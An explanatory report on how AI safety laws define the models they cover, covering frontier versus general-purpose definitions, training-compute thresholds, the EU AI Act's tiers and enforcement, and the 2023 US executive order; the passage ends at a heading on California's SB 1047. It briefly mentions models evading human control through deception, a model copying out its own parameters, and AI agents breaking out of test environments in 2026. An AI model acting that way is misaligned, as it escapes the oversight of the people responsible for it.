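# Frontier AI and General-Purpose AI as Legal Categories: Which Models and Developers a Safety Law Covers

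## What "general-purpose" and "frontier" mean, and how a statute turns them into a scope

Lawmakers use two main categories, general-purpose AI and frontier AI, to decide which AI models a safety law covers. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, from translating a contract to writing software, and other companies can build it into their own products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. The European Union regulates general-purpose models and puts stricter duties on an upper tier of them. California and New York have legislated only for frontier models. The difference matters most to developers of strong models below the frontier, who may have to produce documentation and risk assessments in Europe but fall entirely outside the state laws.

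### Range of tasks and rank among contemporaries

General-purpose AI became a legal concept with the EU's AI Act of 2024, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The survey covers jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the EU. It cites a 2023 review by The Future Society, a policy non-profit, that found no convergence among 28 academic and policy definitions. Before the Act, writers conflated general-purpose AI, generative AI (models that produce text, images or sound) and foundation models (models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks).

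Schwab and colleagues define frontier AI by six features: large scale, the ability to do a variety of tasks, training on vast unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other AI systems, advanced performance, and a high potential impact because of reach and risk. The ability to do a variety of tasks makes a model general-purpose, and advanced performance, which they measure against the state of the art, makes it frontier. On their account, frontier models are a subset of general-purpose models.

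A model can remain general-purpose after it stops being frontier. In a 2023 discussion paper, the UK government named the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as frontier AI. Those models could do just as many things in 2026, but newer ones had overtaken them. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), written for the American think tank Third Way in May 2026, lists seven frontier models, all released after the 2023 models.

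Sexton's list also includes Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral AI. But Schwab and colleagues classify Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere as developers of general-purpose models but not as frontier developers, because third-party estimates put the computing power behind their models below California's legal threshold. Sexton was listing state-of-the-art models from leading laboratories, while Schwab and colleagues applied the statute's threshold. Both classifications can be correct under their own definitions, and a company in Mistral's position would want to know which definition its regulator uses.

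Some dangerous software is neither general-purpose nor frontier AI. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, describe a drug-discovery system that researchers used to find the most toxic molecules it could. It produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The system was built for one kind of task, so it falls outside their definition of frontier AI, and they would leave such tools to more targeted laws.

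### Danger or rank

Several groups have defined frontier AI for their own purposes. Anderljung and colleagues, two dozen researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, defined it to identify what regulation should target. The UK government's briefing *AI Safety Summit* (2023) used the term to set the agenda for the first global summit on the subject, at Bletchley Park. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by AI companies, gives its membership test in *Our mission*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) defined the term in *Frontier AI Auditing* to specify which companies outside auditors should inspect.

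| Source | What makes a model frontier | Turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | It is a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety | Danger |
| UK government | It is general-purpose, does a wide variety of tasks, and matches or exceeds "today's most advanced models" | Rank |
| Seoul commitments | The same, but for "models or systems" and against "the most advanced models" | Rank |
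| Frontier Model Forum | It outperforms all other models that have been in wide deployment for at least 12 months | Rank |
| Brundage and colleagues | It is a general-purpose model or system that trails the best of its day by a year at most, judged on many tests of general ability | Rank |

The danger-based definition covers models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because many of the precautions Anderljung and colleagues propose start before anyone knows what a model can do. Their examples of such capabilities include letting a non-expert design and synthesise a biological weapon, and evading human control through deception. In July 2023 they judged that no deployed foundation model yet appeared to have capabilities this severe, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

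The rank-based definitions differ in what a model has to beat. "Today's most advanced models" could mean the most advanced as of October 2023, a fixed bar that a great many later models clear, or the most advanced at any given time, a moving bar that few clear. The Seoul signatories, who include Cohere and Mistral AI, dropped "today's", which favours the second reading, and limited their promises to frontier models and systems. A signatory whose models trail the best has therefore arguably promised nothing yet about the models it sells.

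The Forum's test is easier to apply because it names a comparison group. A model released in October 2026 qualifies if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use since October 2025 or earlier, even if it lags behind a rival released in July 2026. The Forum says it deliberately made the test wider than the current state of the art to admit more organisations that could contribute to its work. It also lets a company show its rank on assessments of high-risk capabilities instead of ordinary benchmarks, which brings in part of the danger test.

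Brundage and colleagues point out that any test based on time in effect sets the bar at last year's best score, so the number of companies under scrutiny would depend on how fast the whole field improves, regardless of what any one company had built. Very few systems clear the bar when scores rise slowly, because last year's best is then close to this year's, but many clear it when scores jump.

### Why the law needs a measurable stand-in

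None of these definitions is ready for a court to apply, and Anderljung and colleagues say so about their own. A danger test requires someone to assess how likely a model is to have dangerous capabilities before anyone knows whether the law applies, but that assessment is one of the main duties the law would impose. Anderljung and colleagues knew of no rigorous way to make it before training. Some of them preferred to define frontier models by novelty, for instance as any model trained with more compute than those already deployed.

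A definition based on rank is also hard to apply, because a developer would have to compare an unfinished model with its rivals' models, some of them unreleased, on benchmarks that nobody has specified. The answer could change when a competitor releases something better. Judges do rule on vague concepts, as Anderljung and colleagues concede, and a court could hear experts argue about whether a given model was dangerous or advanced, but the ruling would come long after the developer needed to know whether to file a safety plan. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, says in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that this uncertainty leads some companies to comply with rules that do not bind them and others to break rules they did not know applied.

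So drafters look for a proxy. Anderljung and colleagues borrow a list of criteria for a good legal definition: it should cover neither too much nor too little, and be precise, easy to understand, practical to apply and flexible enough to survive technical change. For AI, they add that developers should be able to tell before building a model whether the law will cover it. This favours defining models by how developers plan to train them rather than by what the finished models can do.

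### Counting operations

The usual stand-in is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimal points. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed. The legal thresholds concern the total.)

Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a short formula:

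training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters after a wrong prediction takes about four more.

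Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, shows the formula at work. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its stricter tier if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was almost four times the EU threshold and 38 percent of the state one. By the formula, a model trained on the same text would need about 107 billion parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP and over a trillion to reach 10^26.

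A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of these groups for each token. The formula counts only the parameters that are active for a given token, because the rest do no arithmetic for it. A model with the same 405 billion parameters and the same training text as Llama, but with a tenth of its parameters active at a time, would have a training compute of about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under both thresholds. Using its total parameter count would overstate that compute by a factor of ten. The formula also covers only the main training run. Developers now put substantial compute into later rounds of training, so a statute has to specify whether that compute counts.

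Compute is an appealing measure mostly for practical reasons. Developers plan their compute budgets carefully, so they know roughly how much a model will use before they start training it. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a workable threshold. By their estimate, that much compute cost close to $100 million or more at the time, so a company able to cross the threshold could also afford to comply. But compute may not identify the dangerous models, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

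### The parts of a scope clause

The compute threshold is one part of a statute's scope clause, which defines the models and companies the law covers. It belongs to the model test, which is based on the model's characteristics. Many drafters add a developer test based on the company's size, usually measured by revenue or spending. The clause must also specify which duties apply to each group, set out any exemptions, and give someone the power to change the thresholds.

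How a statute combines its tests matters as much as the figures in them. Adding a second condition with "or" can only widen the set of covered models, while adding it with "and" can only narrow it. The Institute for Law and AI shows this with California's vetoed bill SB 1047, where an early draft offered a performance test as an alternative to the compute threshold and the final text required a minimum training cost in addition to it. Crossing the threshold may be the whole definition, as in the American state laws, or it may create a presumption, as in Europe, where the Commission can also include models below the threshold.

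A scope clause also has to identify what it regulates. A model is the trained core, and a system adds whatever makes the model usable, such as an interface or connections to other software. Duties on a model fall on the company that trained it, while duties on a system can reach a business that merely installed it. Schwab and colleagues found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or its sub-classes in their twenty jurisdictions. Half describe a model, only four describe a system in the EU's sense, and many of the rest leave it unclear which is meant.

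Schwab and colleagues sort these definitions by the mechanism that brings a model into scope, and Llama 3.1 405B can serve to show how the five mechanisms work:

- Under a definition-based rule, Llama is covered if it fits a written description, such as "trained on broad data and able to do many tasks". It does.
- Under a capability-based rule, it is covered if it crosses a numerical threshold. Schwab and colleagues put compute lines here, although compute measures what went into a model and not what it can do.
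- Under a use-context rule, the answer depends on where someone deploys it. Llama in a hospital might be covered when Llama in a video game is not.
- Under a designation rule, it is covered once a public authority names it.
- Under an output-modality rule, it is covered because of the kind of content it produces, in this case text.

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one such definition. Fifteen of those rely only on a written description, the type of output, or both. The other two, the EU and South Korea, add a numerical threshold and a power of designation, and South Korea also adds a use-context test. Numerical thresholds, which dominate the American debate, are therefore rare elsewhere. Of the twenty binding instruments in the survey, fifteen impose duties relevant to general-purpose AI without defining that category.

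A wide scope is easier to justify when the duties are light. Requiring every maker of a general-purpose model to file a short form does little harm, even if a few of them pose no danger. Outside audits are a heavier burden, and Brundage and colleagues note that people differ in how they would weigh needless audits of safe companies against missed audits of dangerous ones. A developer test is one way to manage this tradeoff. American drafters use it to impose more duties on large frontier developers than on small companies that have trained a frontier model.

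Exemptions also determine which models a law covers. Since any definition is likely to catch too much, Anderljung and colleagues want broad and clear exemptions for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous, so that universities and small firms don't need lawyers to learn that the law doesn't apply to them. They also note that an exemption can create a loophole. A developer could stop training just below the threshold and publish the model's parameters, and someone else could then train the model further until the combined total crossed the threshold. To address this, they suggest minimal requirements for open release that would start at a tenth or a hundredth of the main threshold.

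### Who writes the definition, and who may change it

Any fixed compute threshold will become outdated, because better methods get more capability out of the same compute. Anderljung and colleagues considered a threshold that falls by formula as models improve on standard benchmarks, much as some sums in American law rise with the consumer price index. They also considered tying the threshold to the most capable models already shown to be safe, so that the law would cover only models that go beyond them. But a new model can appear weaker and still be riskier if its developer found a more efficient algorithm or a better dataset.

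The Institute for Law and AI discusses a related idea, an "epistemic element," which bases the definition on how well regulators understand a model. American chemicals law has a similar rule. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and any substance not on it is legally new. Likewise, a model would count as frontier until regulators understood it. Someone would still have to decide when they understood it well enough.

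Under any of these schemes, a legislature can write the definition into the statute or leave it to an agency. Agencies can usually act faster and know the subject better, but a statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. A legislature can also combine the two by putting a general definition in the statute and having an agency keep a detailed one current. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, had this structure, with a compute threshold that was to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote its own criteria.

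The history of supercomputer export controls shows the risk of leaving a numerical threshold unchanged. In the 1990s the United States defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed that threshold, so the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, which left the controls weak for several years.

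Agencies are not always quick, however. According to the Institute, a federal rule change normally goes through public notice and comment, which takes several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several more months. Agencies can skip some of these steps for good cause. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on advanced chips.

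Since 2024, American agencies have also had less room to fill gaps in a statute on their own initiative. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice by which federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Institute gives the example of a 2010 Department of Energy decision that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of 1 horsepower or more was too powerful to be small, and the department won because the court deferred to it. Today a court would compare the two readings and choose the better one. An agency that updated the definition of "frontier model" without explicit permission would therefore risk having a court reject its reading.

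Congress can give that permission explicitly, but it has to decide how much to give. If the agency may change only the compute figure, it cannot adapt the definition when compute stops being the right measure. If it may define the term however it likes, unelected officials control who is regulated, and opponents can challenge the statute under constitutional limits on how much rulemaking power Congress can delegate. The existing frontier laws in the United States are state laws, and state legislatures face different constraints because *Loper Bright* concerns federal courts and federal agencies.

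## The European Union: a broad category with a stricter tier inside it

The EU wrote its definitions into the AI Act and gave the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, power to revise the numbers in them. The Act covers any general-purpose model that a company supplies in the EU, whatever the company's size or home country. It imposes heavier duties only on the most advanced models.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

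The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. Software for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not, but a model with no particular purpose had no obvious place in the scheme. The member states' governments added "general purpose AI systems" to their version in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament added duties for foundation models in June 2023. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving those models to codes of conduct. In December, the negotiators agreed on two tiers of binding rules and the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

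The Act therefore classifies risk in two ways. The Mondaq commentary *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and an upper-tier model to a jet engine. Other companies can build the engine into civilian or military machines, and it may be dangerous before anyone knows which kind of machine it will be used in.

### The definition and the 10^23 criterion

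Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently do "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many downstream systems or applications. The article mentions large-scale self-supervised training, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its training data, as a typical case rather than a requirement. The definition applies however the company releases the model, but it excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

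A company can't easily tell from this definition how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission decided that no list of tasks could settle the question. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) instead offer a rule of thumb that a model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. Computer code counts as text. The Commission singled out language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It considers image and video generators narrower but still flexible enough to qualify.

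The 10^23 figure comes indirectly from Recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. The recital suggests treating models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of about that size at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The resulting threshold matches the recital only loosely. One of the eight models has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold, while another has only 600 million but exceeds it because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

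The consultation draft had put the line at 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after concluding that its examples below 10^23 were research models from academic groups and non-profits and did not represent the models the Act should cover.

The criterion is only indicative, and what the model can actually do takes precedence over it. The guidelines work through a series of models with 10^24 FLOP of training compute, ten times the line:

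- A model that learned from a broad range of internet text is probably general-purpose.
- A model that can only transcribe speech is not, although it generates text.
- A model that can only write songs from a prompt is not, although it generates sung words.
- A model that can only play chess or predict the weather fails on both counts, because it has the wrong kind of output and a narrow set of tasks.

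In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold can also qualify if it is general enough. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces these rules and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignores them is taking a risk.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

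The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Many companies adapt someone else's model, and the Act does not specify when that makes them the provider of a new one. The European Commission considers them providers only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

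That threshold is high for large models. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a bank that fine-tuned it would become a provider only after using about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to train a new upper-tier model from scratch. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification with the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model.

If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines substitute a third of the threshold for that model's tier, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the upper tier and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for the lower one. Most models used more compute than the threshold for their tier, so a modifier who doesn't know the original figure usually faces a stricter test than one who does. For Llama, the fallback would be about a quarter of the normal figure.

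A company that becomes a provider by modifying an ordinary model must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original was in the upper tier, the modified model is too, and the company takes on all the upper-tier duties. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the test at first. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) assumed when it consulted on the draft that no existing modification would bring a company into the upper tier.

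### How a model enters the upper tier

The Act calls its upper tier "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This test is relative to other models, and the Commission expects the standard to change as capabilities increase.

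The stricter tier also involves systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. The harm must be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that even a highly capable model belongs in the stricter tier only if it also presents such a risk. In practice, the Commission assumes that the most capable models do unless the provider shows otherwise.

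Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This total covers more than a single training run. It also includes later fine-tuning and the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic data, including data it later discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for testing the model or for failed experiments does not count.

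How the law treats distillation may matter more. A developer that trains a small model on the outputs of a large one does not have to count the compute used to train the large one. A distilled model can therefore stay well below the 10^25 threshold while gaining much of the ability of a model far above it.

Providers may estimate total training compute with an error of up to 30 percent. A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, below the 10^25 threshold, when the true figure was slightly above it.

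**Notification.** Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25. A developer whose estimate is lower must keep counting its compute, even after release. The Commission treats everything the original provider does after the start of the main run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a series of updates could push a model past the threshold.

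**Rebuttal.** The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, supported by actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof and must raise arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption of systemic risk. It cannot rely on its own safeguards. In the Commission's view, a dangerous model remains dangerous even with good safeguards, which belong in the risk management that the upper tier requires.

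The duties continue after a provider files a rebuttal and end only when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments. The Commission can reverse that decision if the facts change.

The Commission can also designate a model for the upper tier on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII are the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark performance, the number of registered end users, and reach in the EU market. Reach is presumed to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users have access to the model. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but must give new reasons.

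*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model for generating proteins, even though its training compute of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the threshold. The argument rests partly on the model's specialised inputs and outputs. Its low compute doesn't prevent designation, but ESM3 would first have to qualify as a general-purpose model, and under the guidelines a model that doesn't produce language, images or video normally doesn't qualify. The Commission would have to find that work on proteins amounts to a wide range of distinct tasks.

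Article 51 also directs the Commission to change the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this by delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object. The article does not limit changes to one direction, so the Commission could lower the threshold if efficient training made smaller models dangerous. It can also add benchmarks as further indicators. The European Commission's online version of *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, still has the original threshold of 10^25.

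### What each tier owes

Article 53 sets the duties for every provider, and Article 55 adds duties for the upper tier. Article 52 contains the duty to notify the Commission, and Article 54 contains the duty to appoint a representative.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open-source | Upper-tier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
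| Give companies that build on the model information about it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | No | Yes |
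| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption rests on the idea that a company that publishes its model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use has already been transparent. These reveal little about the training data, so the company must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data. The exemption does not apply to upper-tier models.

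To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's parameters and also meet the European Commission's conditions on licensing and payment. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It can't limit use to research or require companies to negotiate separately once they have a certain number of users, but it can include narrow restrictions on dangerous uses. The developer also may not make money from access, so a model available only through the developer's own website with paid advertisements does not qualify. The developer may sell optional support.

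Upper-tier providers must address risks that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Reportable incidents include serious security breaches, and the AI Office counts both the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying out its own parameters as such breaches.

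These duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has the later deadline.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states its duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to upper-tier providers. It requires them to write a safety framework and, under Commitment 8, to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

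OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the Code's signatories, according to the news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta declined to sign, as the trade site PPC Land reported in 2025. It has the same legal duties as the signatories but must show how it meets them by other means. The Commission suggests that companies outside the Code compare their own measures with it point by point, and warns them to expect more requests for information and access to their models. Signatories get a simpler review, and the Commission may reduce their fines for commitments they have kept.

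### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over these providers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments to the Act that entered into force a few days earlier delayed the rules on high-risk systems but left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

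The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and says upper-tier providers received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One concerned safety, security and independent evaluation, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 instead reports that more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, received questions about safety and security.

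The Commission's tone sharpened in September, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments. At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to get their advanced models under control and said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to the trade site etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

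In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies to its August requests. A request is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

There is little public evidence on the size of each tier. If Mondaq's account is right, there are more than 30 providers of general-purpose models, because the companies that had published summaries or joined the talks are in addition to those that received requests. Providers notify the Commission, which has not named even the companies it questioned in August, so it is hard to tell who has notified. Signing the Code is weak evidence that a provider is in the upper tier, because any provider may sign.

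### Arguments for and against the design

The best argument for the broad lower tier is that it helps companies that build on other people's models. A business that sells a hiring tool has its own duties under the Act, and it cannot meet them without knowing what the underlying model can do and where it fails. If the law covered only frontier models, a business that chose a cheaper model would have no right to documentation. The Act gives it that right in most cases, and also lets it complain to the AI Office about a provider that breaks the rules.

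The argument for the upper tier is that it can still apply as capabilities change. The commentary in Mondaq gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model whose skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities appears to come from its broader ability to understand and modify code. A law that listed dangerous uses in advance might have missed Mythos, but a test of general capability would have covered it. The upper tier also came before some similar proposals from the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators and coordination on safety in September 2026. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Europe had put much of this into law a year earlier.

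Critics can object that the lower tier burdens companies that pose little danger. Small companies can meet the 10^23 criterion. By the Commission's method of estimating compute from hardware, 10^23 FLOP takes about 56,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 processor running at half its peak speed, which would cost about $112,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The Act has no developer test that would exempt a start-up spending this much.

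The main reply is that the lower tier requires paperwork that a competent developer mostly has already, and open-source developers have even fewer obligations. Providers of older models also don't have to retrain them to fix problems in past training data. More than 30 companies had no published summary a year after the duty began, perhaps because the paperwork is harder than it looks, or because they saw no urgency until the Commission could fine them.

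The burden is much heavier in the upper tier, and some of it comes from vague requirements. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the Code requires elaborate safety frameworks, with measurable risk tiers and thresholds for unacceptable risk, but gives too little guidance on turning them into a working system. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) begins to fill this gap by setting priorities for implementing Commitment 8 and providing a detailed checklist. It covers only that commitment, and it came out in October, more than a year after the duties began.

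A more serious objection is that ordinary models are crossing the 10^25 line. On the same assumptions about chips and prices, 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million, which many companies can afford. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were expected to cross the line within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to making one.

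The rebuttal procedure and the power to amend offer ways to correct the threshold, but rebuttal is slow when the threshold is wrong for a whole class of models. Each provider has to make its own case while complying with the duties it disputes. It also has to show that its model falls short of "the most advanced" without an official benchmark for what that means. The Commission could supply one, but LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February 2026 put systemic-risk criteria among its lower priorities. The same note listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority, though a review may not lead to a change.

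Raising the threshold frequently would also make it harder to plan around. Even a well-chosen threshold would not settle what happens to a model that was among the most advanced when its provider notified the Commission but has since fallen far behind. The guidelines provide for later reassessment of models that the Commission designated, but they describe no comparable process for a model that entered the upper tier through its training compute.

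## The first American definitions: the 2023 executive order and California's vetoed SB 1047

The first two American measures to single out advanced AI models set a threshold of 10^26 training operations, ten times as high as the EU's. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models above that threshold, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 1047 would have put safety duties on models above the same threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Laws in California and New York now use the 10^26 figure.

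### The executive order's two definitions

Biden (2023), in *Executive Order 14110*, introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". Governments have long called a technology dual-use when people can turn it to good or harmful ends, as with nuclear physics or the genetics of viruses. To meet the order's definition, a model had to have four features:

- It learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision.
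- It had at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It was useful in a wide range of contexts.
- It performed at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The first and last closely resemble capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues had warned about three months earlier. As in the EU, a model's safeguards did not affect whether it met the definition.

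A test based on danger is hard to apply before a model is trained, so the order also used numerical thresholds. It told the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or planned to. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's parameters, how they protected those parameters, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave. Commerce was to set the criteria for which models this covered and update them regularly. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins.

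A model could meet one definition but not the other. The think tank CNAS (2023) took "dual-use foundation model" to mean highly capable general-purpose models such as GPT-4, but no model released by then was known to have crossed the 10^26 threshold. Even Llama 3.1 405B, released nine months later, fell well short of it. If that model had been excellent at breaking into computer networks, it would have met the written definition, but Meta would still have had nothing to report under the interim rule.

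By contrast, ESM3, the protein model from the European debate, was trained with 10^24 operations. That is ten times the biological threshold, assuming its training data counted as mainly biological sequences. But a model that works only on proteins can hardly be used in a wide range of contexts, as the definition required. The interim rule covered "any model" over the threshold, so ESM3's developer would probably have had to report it even though it did not fit the category the rule was meant to define.

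### Why 10^26

The order does not explain why it uses 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues had given that figure as an example of a workable threshold in July 2023, and the drafters may have taken it from them or chosen it independently.

The drafters probably wanted a threshold above existing models so that the government would hear about the first model of this size before anyone could use it. Companies had to report planned training as well as completed models. The scheme treated unusually large amounts of computing power as an early warning. In a 2026 collection of AI definitions from Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues compare it to older controls on nuclear and biological research, in which unusual materials serve that purpose.

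A second threshold, for hardware, fits this reading. Owners of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second had to report it. Such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or about 23 days at half speed. The government would therefore have known who planned to train a model above the 10^26 threshold and who had the machines to train one within a month.

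The high threshold also exempted anyone who could not spend around $100 million on a training run from the duty. But it gave early warning only if danger came with the next increase in scale. If a smaller model had become dangerous first, the government would have had to find out some other way, at least until Commerce changed the criteria.

According to Lenhart and colleagues, AI companies mostly found the definition manageable because they were already testing their models for these risks. They worried more about how much sensitive technical information they would have to disclose. Civil rights and labour groups objected that the order's most concrete category of model dealt only with national security, while surveillance and discrimination were covered only by the order's weaker provisions.

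Commerce proposed reporting rules that kept the 10^26 threshold. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, ending the reporting scheme after less than fifteen months. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records the revocation in the notes to the US Code.

### How SB 1047's definition changed
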